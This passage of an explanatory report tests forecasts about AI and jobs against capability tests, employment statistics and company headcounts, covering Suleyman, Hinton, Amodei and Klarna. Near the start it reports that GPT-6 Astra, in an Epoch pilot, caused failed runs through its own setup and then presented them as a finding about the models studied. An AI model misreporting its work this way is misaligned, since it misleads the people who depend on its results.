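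Epoch AI has also tested AI on its own employees' work, using the standard closest to "fully automated". Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of Epoch's requirements for its staff. Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

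Epoch repeated the exercise in November with the newest models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability.

This is the best evidence that the strict version of the forecast had not come true by late 2026, but it has two weaknesses. Epoch is a small research organisation, and its work differs from a law firm's. Epoch also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always make AI look incapable. An assessment of Suleyman's forecast should therefore still count the chart task.

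Two other tests are less useful here. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which has 206 tasks in 11 fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first and criticised GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They prefer fields where the best models will matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. Those fields are a reasonable choice for comparing models, but Suleyman was talking about ordinary office work, and of the four occupations he named, only law is clearly among the 11 fields. The other test, OSWorld 2.0, measures whether AI can operate a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent and took roughly 40 minutes a task. Most office work requires that skill but also requires getting the content right, such as calculating the correct tax as well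 as filling in the form.

The ideal test for August 2027 would combine GDPval's range of occupations with APEX-Agents' messy files. Human judges would mark the work and, as Epoch does, accept it only if nobody had to fix it. Until such a test exists, a checker can reasonably say that AI matches professionals on most short, well-specified office tasks but can't yet do most office work without needing correction.

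### Do firms let AI work unsupervised?

There is less evidence on adoption, because business surveys tend to ask whether a firm uses AI but seldom whether anyone checks its output. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to summarise a document, then reads the document anyway, counts as a user. For this criterion, a survey would have to ask who now does each task on the list and who checks the result before it goes to a client.

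Gartner's finding that 17 percent of organisations had deployed AI agents sets a rough ceiling on the share that have handed most of their office work to AI, since a firm without agents is unlikely to have done so. Many firms with agents presumably use them for a few tasks and check the output. Angelo cites a 2025 Thomson Reuters report in which lawyers, accountants and auditors were trying AI on particular tasks such as document review, with marginal gains in productivity. That report predates the current models, so it works better as a baseline than as a description of late 2026.

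By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26 percent of the company's own research work in September 2026. If a company with its own frontier models and strong reasons to use them is still well short of half, most accountancy firms are unlikely to pass half within a year. The forecast will probably fail on this reading, even if AI becomes able to do the tasks.

### Have the workers gone?

The checker needs to include this question only because headlines raised it. To pass, the forecast would need employment in the four occupations to halve in 18 months. Reported cuts are far smaller than that even across the broader economy, where Angelo reports about 55,000 American job cuts attributed to AI in 2025. The forecast will almost certainly fail this test, but the checker should count that failure against the headline writers rather than Suleyman.

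### The June clarification

Suleyman made the same point himself in June 2026 on Decoder, a podcast from the technology site The Verge. In the transcript, *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, the interviewer reads him the February quotation, says it implies that lawyers and accountants will have no jobs in a year, and asks whether that is still his timeline. Suleyman replies, "No, no, no. Hold on a sec". He was objecting to the interviewer's reading, not withdrawing the date. He pointed out that he had said "tasks", and "that does not mean jobs".

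One way to tell whether a clarification explains a statement or replaces it is to insert the new meaning into the original sentence. "Most of those tasks, though not the jobs, will be fully automated" still makes sense, so on this point Suleyman was explaining his statement, and the interviewer had read too much into it.

Other parts of his June answer don't match his February claim. He said that parts of jobs, such as sending an email or putting together a PowerPoint, would "increasingly" become automated, and that people would be spared "narrow administrative menial tasks". In February he had said "most" and "fully", and had begun with "most, if not all, professional tasks". Professional tasks include work that isn't menial, such as drafting a contract. In June he replaced a bold claim with one that was already true, since software has been taking over routine office work for decades.

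The interviewer pressed Suleyman on whether a lawyer's job would look totally different within the year if AI did most of the tasks. He repeated the distinction between tasks and jobs and did not say whether he stood by the date. He also said that AI would eventually automate "tasks, jobs, roles", and that people could argue about whether this would take a few years or twenty.

When asked how he knew that chatbots had reached human level, he said that his AI assistant's daily briefing was better than what his chief of staff could produce. One executive's satisfaction can't serve as a resolution criterion, but his answer suggests that by "human-level" he may mean useful to a busy person, a lower bar than Epoch's.

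Press accounts of the June clarification again made the February forecast less clear. Mousicos left out "most" when quoting the forecast. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* quoted it in full, but described the June claim as about "mundane" office tasks. A checker should keep the February forecast with its deadline and record the June remarks separately, without a deadline. Otherwise, any speaker could escape a forecast by softening it before it fell due.

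### Hinton and the radiologists

Suleyman's forecast is still open, so an older one better shows how much the choice of question matters. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. Deep learning is the technique behind most modern AI.

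AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades public predictions, marks Hinton's forecast "missed". It would have counted the forecast as met if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, with demand or headcount falling. Instead, the number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3 percent, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That count begins two years before Hinton spoke and ends two years after his deadline, but growth on that scale makes a collapse in between unlikely.

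But Hinton said that AI would "do better", which is a claim about capability, and headcount is a poor test of it because headcount could have risen even if he was right. American doctors train for about five years after medical school to become radiologists, so most of those who qualified in 2021 had started at about the time he spoke. They would have entered the profession even if AI had surpassed radiologists in 2020. Hospitals might also have kept radiologists for legal reasons, or ordered more scans because readings had become cheaper.

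Diagnostic accuracy is a fairer test, and breast screening has some of the best evidence. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman et al., 2021) reviewed the research just as the five years ran out. In three large studies that compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in practice, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together. In five smaller laboratory studies, every AI system was more accurate than a single radiologist. Those five support Hinton's prediction, but they were small and prone to bias, and radiologists may read scans differently in a laboratory than in a clinic. The three large studies are better evidence, and they show that he was wrong about 2021.

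AI has done much better since. Hernström and colleagues (2025) described a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI system marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk, so that two radiologists read only the riskiest and one read the rest. Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. The trial is strong evidence that AI improves breast screening, which is only one part of radiology. It doesn't show that AI alone does better than radiologists, because a radiologist still read every scan.

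The usual quotation also leaves out a hedge. In the recording of his 2016 remarks, Hinton added that it "might be 10 years", which would put his outer deadline in late 2026 and mean judging him on today's systems instead of those of 2021. Lohr (2025), in the New York Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, reported that Hinton thought he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Unlike Suleyman in June, he also conceded that he had been wrong about the timing, though not the direction.

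Hinton's advice can be judged separately from his forecast, and headcount is the right kind of evidence for judging the advice. A young doctor who ignored him in 2016 would have qualified in about 2021, when radiologists were in short supply. The research that AI Forecast Ledger cites projects that the number of American radiologists will grow by another 25.7 percent between 2023 and 2055, and that the shortage will persist. A three-decade projection deserves little trust when the technology is changing this fast. But however good AI eventually becomes at reading scans, a hospital that stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have regretted it by 2021.

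## Testing job-loss forecasts against employment data

Headcount is the right test for a job-loss claim, although it was a poor test of Hinton's forecast about how well AI would read scans. Governments count jobs every month, fairly accurately, but they don't record why an employer cut a job or never advertised it, so it is hard to tell whether AI was responsible.

On May 28, 2025, Axios published the best-known recent job-loss claim, from an interview with Dario Amodei. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he said that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent in the next one to five years. The deadline is therefore the end of May 2030. This is the reporters' paraphrase, so a reader can't tell whether "could" was Amodei's hedge or theirs. The article also quotes him directly on a future in which cancer is cured and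 "20% of people don't have jobs". The unemployment rate is a better measure than the share of people without jobs, which would be useless as a criterion because about 41 percent of Americans aged 16 and over already have no job. Most of them are retired, studying or looking after a family.

### A forecast or a warning

Amodei's statement is best treated as a hedged forecast that he made in order to warn people. He told Axios that "the first step is warn", and he hoped to push the government and other AI companies into preparing. But the article doesn't make his forecast conditional on nobody acting. He said most people were "unaware that this is about to happen", and he compared the situation to a train that nobody could stop, only steer ten degrees in another direction.

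His remedies support that reading. One was for the government to take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of an AI model and redistribute the money. This tax would help people who had lost their jobs but wouldn't prevent the losses. If Congress had passed it and unemployment had then risen to 12 percent, that part of his forecast would still have come true.

Some warnings are conditional, and a checker shouldn't mark them wrong just because the harm never came. Suppose an engineer warns that a river will flood a town unless the town raises its flood wall, and the town raises the wall and stays dry. To judge the warning, a checker has to find out how high the river rose. The engineer was right if it rose above the height of the old wall, and wrong if it never came near that height, even though the town took the advice.

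To test a forecast about AI and jobs, a checker would similarly look at what happened where nobody took precautions. The US federal government has still taken almost none. Anthropic's economic policy framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), consists almost entirely of proposals. The only relevant step it credits to the federal government is investment accounts for newborn children, which Anthropic concedes do "not cushion near-term displacement". Some employers may have kept staff because of Amodei's warning, but they would have had to do so on an enormous scale to explain why unemployment is so low.

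A warning can also be worth giving when the harm is unlikely. A one-in-ten chance of ten million more people out of work would justify a good deal of preparation, and marking the speaker wrong if the harm didn't come would be unfair. But that defence works only if the speaker states the odds, and the article gives none from Amodei.

### What 10 percent unemployment means

The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is out of work. The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, so people who have stopped looking are not counted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put the American labour force at 170.5 million in November 2026, with 6.9 million unemployed, a rate of 4.0 percent. Ten percent would be about 17.1 million, so the low end of Amodei's range means roughly 10.2 million more unemployed people than in November 2026, and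 the high end means 27.2 million more.

About 163.6 million Americans have a job. The low end of the forecast would require one in 16 of them to lose it and still be looking for another, assuming the labour force stays the same size.

AI would also have to cause the rise in unemployment, so the resolution criterion should exclude a rise to 10 percent caused by a financial crisis or another pandemic. One workable rule is that unemployment must rise clearly more among workers whose jobs AI can do. A March 2026 Anthropic study found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, unemployment instead rose much more among workers with little exposure to AI, who are more likely to work in person. The rule isn't perfect, because job losses in a deep slump caused by AI would spread to less exposed workers. For example, cooks could lose their jobs when laid-off analysts stop eating out.

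### Two paths to 10 percent

Unemployment was about 4.2 percent when Amodei spoke. To reach 10 percent by May 2030 at a steady pace, it would have to rise 5.8 percentage points in 60 months, or just under 0.1 points a month.

Axios described a less steady course, in which business leaders see the savings from replacing people "almost overnight" and the public realises only when it is too late. A simple model of this holds unemployment from other causes at 4.2 percent and adds unemployment caused by AI, which doubles every six months and reaches 5.8 percentage points in May 2030.

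| Month | Straight line | Late, accelerating path | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 5.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| November 2026 | 5.9% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| November 2027 | 7.1% | 4.4% | |
| November 2028 | 8.3% | 4.9% | |
| November 2029 | 9.4% | 7.1% | |
| May 2030 | 10.0% | 10.0% | |

The actual figures rule out a straight-line rise in unemployment. In November 2026 the rate was 1.9 percentage points below that line, a difference of about 3.3 million people, which is far too large to be sampling error. The earliest date in the "one to five years" forecast has also passed without the predicted rise.

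But the figures can't distinguish the late path from one on which AI never raises unemployment. On the late path, AI would have put only about 77,000 people out of work by November 2026. That effect is too small to pick out, because the unemployment rate fell by half a point over the previous year and AI wouldn't add that much until August 2028.

Suppose that in May 2025 a reader thought unemployment was equally likely to rise steadily to 10 percent, to rise to 10 percent late, or not to rise. The reader would have put the chance of 10 percent unemployment at two in three. The interim check rules out the steady rise and leaves the other two equally likely, so the chance falls to one in two and the forecast is still open.

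On the late path, unemployment would also have to rise by more than four percentage points, or over seven million people, in the final year alone. Unemployment rose by five points over the entire Great Recession of 2007 to 2009.

The November unemployment rate needs care too, because it can fall without anyone finding work. Over the previous year, the number of Americans with jobs fell by about 120,000, while the labour force shrank by about a million. If the share of people in the labour force had stayed the same and no more of them had found jobs, the rate would have been about 5.0 percent instead of 4.0. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) quotes the economist Dean Baker, who said job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which he thought was enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is near zero.

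Some of the people who left the labour force could be office workers who had given up looking for work, but other figures in the same release make a large hidden job loss less likely. The number of people who want a job but aren't looking for one fell by 547,000 in November. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over fell from 2.9 to 2.4 percent in a year. Even the adjusted rate of 5.0 percent is well below the straight line.

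### How researchers measure exposure

Since the national rate shows little at this stage, economists look for earlier signs by comparing jobs that AI can do with jobs that it can't. To do this, they measure each occupation's exposure, which is the share of its tasks that AI can do or that people use it for.

The most widely used measure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated the tasks in O*NET. A task scores 1 if a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could make it at least twice as fast by itself, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. These scores measure what AI could do in theory. Anthropic's March study combined them with records of what people use Claude for at work. A task counts in full if Claude does it outright and half if Claude only assists, and tasks that take more of a worker's time carry more weight.

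An imaginary paralegal spends 50 percent of the week drafting standard letters, 30 percent researching cases and 20 percent meeting clients. If AI could double the speed of drafting and research, the job's theoretical exposure is 80 percent. If paralegals have Claude write the letters but only consult it on research, exposure by Anthropic's measure is 65 percent, because drafting time counts in full and research time counts half.

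In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94 percent of the work, but Claude covered 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 percent. About 30 percent of American workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, worked in occupations with no coverage.

Both measures have weaknesses. Eloundou's ratings reflect the models of early 2023, and Anthropic's usage data come from one company's customers, who use Claude heavily for programming. High exposure also does not mean that a job is about to disappear.

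### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of a possible AI effect is among the youngest workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

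They found no widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. They report this as a gap of 19 percent, because for every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been if their number had grown as it did in other jobs. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

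The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. If it kept widening at that pace, it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030. This is a crude extrapolation, and the paper contains no forecast. It suggests that the first part of Amodei's forecast, about entry-level jobs, is closer to coming true than the second part, about unemployment, but would still not come true on time. The 36 percent would also be a shortfall relative to other young workers, while Amodei spoke of jobs being wiped out. On that stricter measure, the fall so far is 11 percent in three and a half years.

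The study's data also show that the forecast's unemployment rate would require more job losses than its prediction about entry-level work. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. If the whole country had similar proportions and half of those exposed jobs disappeared, fewer than 4.7 million people would lose their jobs. Unemployment would rise to less than 7 percent, even if all of them kept looking for work. Some entry-level workers are older than 25, but AI would probably have to displace many experienced workers as well for unemployment to reach 10 percent.

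Several findings suggest that AI is a cause. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people have Claude do tasks outright, and it doesn't appear where Claude mainly assists. The link between AI exposure and the decline weakens with workers' age. The results were similar without technology firms and computer occupations, and with five other measures of exposure.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, so young people in them may be struggling because of something else that affects graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. When the authors compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 to 9 points and was only weakly significant. But this adjustment could remove part of AI's effect, because AI is best at the written-down knowledge that people learn in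 college and may harm graduates for that reason. The true figure could be anywhere between 9 and 18 points, or outside that range if other factors affect the gap.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the payroll records but only about 2 points, within the margin of error, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the research, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revisions of the survey's population weights. It describes the results as early indicators and says that how much of the gap AI caused is not yet known.

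France shows a similar pattern in hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. The Banque de France, the country's central bank, published their study, *Generative AI*, in October 2026. It covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office jobs.

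Those figures don't necessarily mean large job losses, because the same study found that fewer permanent contracts were also ending. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively didn't differ significantly from that at other firms. This comparison is rather weak evidence that AI has eliminated no jobs, because firms that adopt AI may already have been growing faster for other reasons, and that growth could hide losses from AI.

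In Canada, by contrast, the national statistics agency, Statistics Canada, found little evidence in November 2026 that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. An earlier study for the agency, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses had been hiring less since chatbots became widely available, also regardless of exposure. If hiring falls just as much for jobs that AI can't do, AI is unlikely to be the main reason.

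That evidence is inconclusive even for Canada. Mehdi and Frenette couldn't separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and the trade dispute with the United States. The Bank of Canada has also found that unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI increasingly struggle to find work.

### Unemployment and the mix of jobs

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, looked at unemployment instead of hiring. He wrote in a July 2026 essay that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market (discussed in Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). McCrory noted that job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people. His more direct evidence was that unemployment had not worsened, relative to other workers, for those whose jobs contain many tasks that people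 automate with Claude.

McCrory and his colleague Maxim Massenkoff had set out the method in the March study. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, which asks unemployed people about their last job. They compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30 percent who had no exposure, before and after ChatGPT's release. The gap between the groups had barely changed since the release.

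They estimate that the method can detect a rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group relative to the other. The exposed group is a quarter of the American labour force, or some 43 million people, so the smallest detectable effect is around 430,000 people. That is a small fraction of the 10.2 million in Amodei's forecast, and the test would easily detect a white-collar recession. But on the late path in the table, it would detect nothing until about February 2028, even if everyone AI put out of work came from the exposed group.

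The method can also miss young people who never get a first job. The survey has no previous occupation to record for them, and many go back to studying or stop looking, so they don't count as unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore measured hiring separately and found that people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022. The result was barely statistically significant, but it was in the same direction as the payroll study's.

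Lichtenberg's headline claims too much, because McCrory's data end in mid-2026 and Amodei's deadline is in 2030. McCrory also forecast that AI would not make unemployment noticeably higher in a year's time. On the late path, AI would have added only about a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment by July 2027, so he and Amodei could both be right. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) reports that McCrory thought future systems might replace workers more than current ones do, and that the weak hiring of young people deserved watching.

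The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks a different quantity, the mix of occupations in the American workforce. Its researchers explained in an article for the think tank Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk. They found no such shift in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Lab's October 2025 findings, reproduced in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, show that the mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before generative AI became widespread. A later update, which Fortune (2026) quoted in February, again described "stability, not major disruption". Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports a similar conclusion from the Lab's more recent tracking.

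This is good evidence against large job losses so far, but weaker evidence about entry-level work, because the mix of occupations stays the same if a bank hires fewer junior analysts and keeps more senior ones. The Yale and Stanford results are therefore compatible.

### Why the cause is hard to find

Two other changes affected the American labour market at about the time ChatGPT was released. The first was a rise in interest rates, which began eight months earlier, in March 2022. When borrowing costs more, firms tend to hire less. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the diagnosis that AI caused young workers' troubles "flawed", and the Stanford team credits them with suggesting a check for the effect of interest rates.

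That check didn't support the interest-rate explanation. Jobs that are sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have low exposure to AI, and allowing for this sensitivity left the gap for young workers almost unchanged. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. But the sensitivity measure is based on data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) also still linked weak hiring to elevated interest rates and inflation.

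The second change was the end of a hiring boom. Early in the pandemic, employment of young people held up much better in exposed jobs, which they could often do from home. By mid-2020 the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on the least exposed, relative to 2018 and 2019. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 only reversed the earlier gain, so anyone measuring from the peak would wrongly attribute them to AI. The other 17 are harder to explain as a correction, because the exposed occupations had already returned to their old position by November 2022 and then kept falling.

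Remote work could matter in another way, if employers find it harder to train beginners at a distance. Jobs that people can do from home are often ones AI can do, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that allowing for remote work made little difference. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls, found that doing so considerably weakened the link with AI.

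The gap came from hiring, since the Stanford study found that young workers in exposed jobs were leaving or losing them less often than before. This makes the cause harder to identify than if firms were dismissing people, because a dismissal has a date and often a stated reason (though not always the real one).

Hiring can fall sharply without any loss of jobs. If 20 employees leave a firm of 100 in a year, it has to hire 20 to stay the same size. If only 12 leave the next year, it has to hire only 12. Hiring has fallen by 40 percent, and the firm still has 100 employees. The French figures may partly reflect this, since both hires and departures fell in France.

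A general hiring slowdown can also look like an effect of AI. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so people typically enter them at 22 or later, while many people in other jobs started at 18. If every employer stopped hiring, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds would fall faster in exposed jobs than in others, because more workers of that age in exposed jobs would normally be new hires. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found a similar gap between exposed and other jobs among 18- to 21-year-olds, and among jobs that don't need a degree, so a hiring slowdown is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

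Official statistics don't resolve these questions. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that natural disasters, economic disruptions and seasonal trends also affect the unemployment rate and claims for unemployment benefits. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI remains modest. The evidence so far supports the conclusion that AI has not caused large overall job losses, but has probably contributed to weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States.

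### How Amodei and Altman revised their views

Amodei restated his forecast more broadly in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned that it could create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay.

In May, Amodei sounded much more hopeful. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that he told a New York audience that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people do the remaining 10 percent, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal because they made coal cheaper to use. Similarly, cheaper legal advice might lead people to buy so much more of it that lawyers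 stay busy.

Whether workers keep their jobs as they become more productive depends on how much more people buy. If lawyers become ten times as productive but clients want only five times as much advice, half the lawyers lose their jobs. So Amodei could accept the Jevons argument and still expect large losses, at least for a while. He said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "this big disruption". In the remarks that Lichtenberg quotes, he doesn't withdraw the figures or the deadline, so the May 2025 forecast should still be tested against both.

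In June Amodei returned to his more pessimistic view, saying that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Anthropic was more cautious in its policy framework that month, writing that some displacement might be intrinsic, "though we cannot say how much", and that it couldn't forecast AI's capabilities with confidence even a few years ahead. That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with a five-year forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment.

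The framework helps with checking the forecast because it uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger for its proposals. Anthropic would have little reason to object if a checker judged its chief executive's forecast by the same measure. The framework describes about 5 percent unemployment as a baseline economy and about 10 percent as "recession-level disruption", but gives no date or probability for either. It also recommends watching wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labour force, which is sensible because the shrinking labour force lowered the unemployment rate in 2026. By November Amodei was warning about entry-level office jobs again.

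Sam Altman was plainer about changing his view. He said in a virtual interview for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia in May 2026 that he had expected "more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs being eliminated by now". Mousicos quotes him as adding that his "intuitions were just off".

Altman didn't say how many jobs he had expected to disappear, so nobody can work out how wrong he was. His admission also doesn't count as a miss for Amodei, whose deadline is four years later. But the words "by now" show that the head of a leading AI company had expected the losses to appear early. A forecaster who now says the losses were always going to come late should be able to show that they said so before 2026. Amodei can partly do this, since the Axios article described a sudden change that the public would notice too late. But in the same article, the earliest date for 10 percent unemployment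 was only a year away.

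## Checking what executives say AI did to their own workforce

Chief executives can decide how many people their own companies employ, though they can't set the national unemployment rate. An executive who predicts that AI will shrink the staff can make the forecast come true by stopping hiring, whether or not the AI works. A correct forecast is therefore weak evidence that the executive understood the technology. The outcome is easier to check, however, because companies that sell shares or bonds to the public have to publish annual reports, which usually give the number of employees.

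Many of these statements describe what has already happened, such as AI doing the work of a certain number of people or a department shrinking by a certain amount. A checker can assess them in the same way, by asking whether the staff shrank as described and whether AI took over the work.

### From announcement to headcount

Suppose a firm starts the year with 1,000 employees. Over the year, 100 resign or retire, and the firm lays off 50 and hires 90, which leaves it with 940. Its chief executive could truthfully say that 150 people left (the gross loss), that the firm laid off 50, or that it shrank by 60 (the net loss). If the firm then pays a contractor whose 60 employees do the same work, AI has not replaced any workers.

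The checker should compare the headcount in the last annual report before the announcement with the one in the latest report, and check that both cover the same legal entity and treat consultants the same way. The checker should then find out how many people left and joined, whether the firm sold a business, and whether it pays outsiders for work employees used to do. Interviews are useful for learning how people left, which annual reports often don't explain, but they are less reliable for totals because executives round numbers and choose their own starting dates. It also helps to look at headcounts from a few years before the AI arrived, in case the staff was already shrinking.

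### Klarna and the 700 agents

Klarna is a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers pay later. On February 27, 2024, it announced that its new AI assistant, built with OpenAI, was "doing the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". According to Klarna (2024), the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. The company also said that customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and were as satisfied as with human agents.

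This was a claim about work, not jobs, and the figure of 700 depends heavily on how many chats an agent is assumed to handle at once. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations take about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for some 2,600 full-time agents handling one chat at a time. The figure falls to 700 if each agent handles nearly four at once, which is possible in text chat, so the claim isn't absurd.

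The 700 agents could not have shown up in Klarna's headcount either, because the company outsources its customer service. Klarna's *Annual report* for 2025 describes those agents as "not part of Klarna's workforce". If the assistant eliminated 700 jobs, they were jobs at Klarna's suppliers. By coincidence, Klarna had also laid off about 700 of its own employees, as Silicon Canals' *Klarna unveils AI Assistant powered by OpenAI* points out, but that was in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

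Klarna's own staff shrank too. Banking Dive took the first three figures below from Klarna's filing to sell shares in the United States, and the last comes from the annual report.

| End of year | Employees | Change | Events during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,527 | | About 700 layoffs in May |
| 2023 | 4,352 | −1,175 | Hiring stopped in September |
| 2024 | 3,422 | −930 | AI assistant announced; checkout business sold |
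| 2025 | 2,795 | −627 | Some customer service returned to people |

Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gave roughly accurate totals in interviews. In the summer of 2024 he said the company had gone from about 5,000 positions to 3,800 in a year "by simply not hiring", according to Verdict. That December he put the headcount at 3,500, and Fortune (2024) reported that it had fallen mostly because Klarna didn't replace people who left.

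It is harder to tell how much AI contributed to the fall in headcount. In the filing, Klarna attributed the fall to a "strategic decision to reduce our overall headcount", to AI and to "focusing on what really matters". Some of the staff may also have left with the checkout business. More than half of the fall over 2023 and 2024 came in 2023, before the assistant went live. Fintech Takes, a newsletter on financial technology, found that Klarna's spending on customer service and operations also fell more in 2023 ($47 million) than in 2024 ($37 million). The 2024 saving therefore does not by itself show that the assistant succeeded, even though it is close to the $40 million that Klarna had expected the assistant to add to that year's profit. The assistant may still have contributed, because savings from other sources could have run out by then.

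According to CFO Dive, Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that Klarna had slowed its AI-driven job cuts after deciding they had gone too far. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes a plan for people to serve VIP customers while AI answered the easy questions, and a test of a scheme in which agents, some recruited from Klarna's own customers, log in on demand. Many people took the slowdown as proof that the experiment had failed, but these changes are more limited than that. Sacra also reports that by early 2026 Klarna was crediting its assistant with the work of more than 850 agents.

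The annual report doesn't support the idea of a large rehiring either. Klarna's headcount fell by another 18 percent in 2025. The report counts 740 departures, without separating resignations from dismissals. Given the fall in headcount, between 113 and 168 people must have joined. (This is a range because the report gives two different figures for the number of employees at the start of the year.) The number of consultants also fell, from 419 to 354, which suggests that Klarna wasn't replacing employees with consultants. But the new on-demand agents might not count as employees, in which case the headcount would exclude them, just as it excluded the original 700.

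Klarna's staff shrank about as much as Siemiatkowski said, mostly without layoffs, but the claim about the 700 agents remains unverified. To settle it, Klarna would have to publish how many outsourced agents it was paying for before and after it introduced the assistant. Siemiatkowski's August 2024 forecast is also still open. He said the company was thinking "directionally" of about 2,000 employees, but Fortune (2024) quotes him as refusing to set a deadline.

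### IBM and the back office

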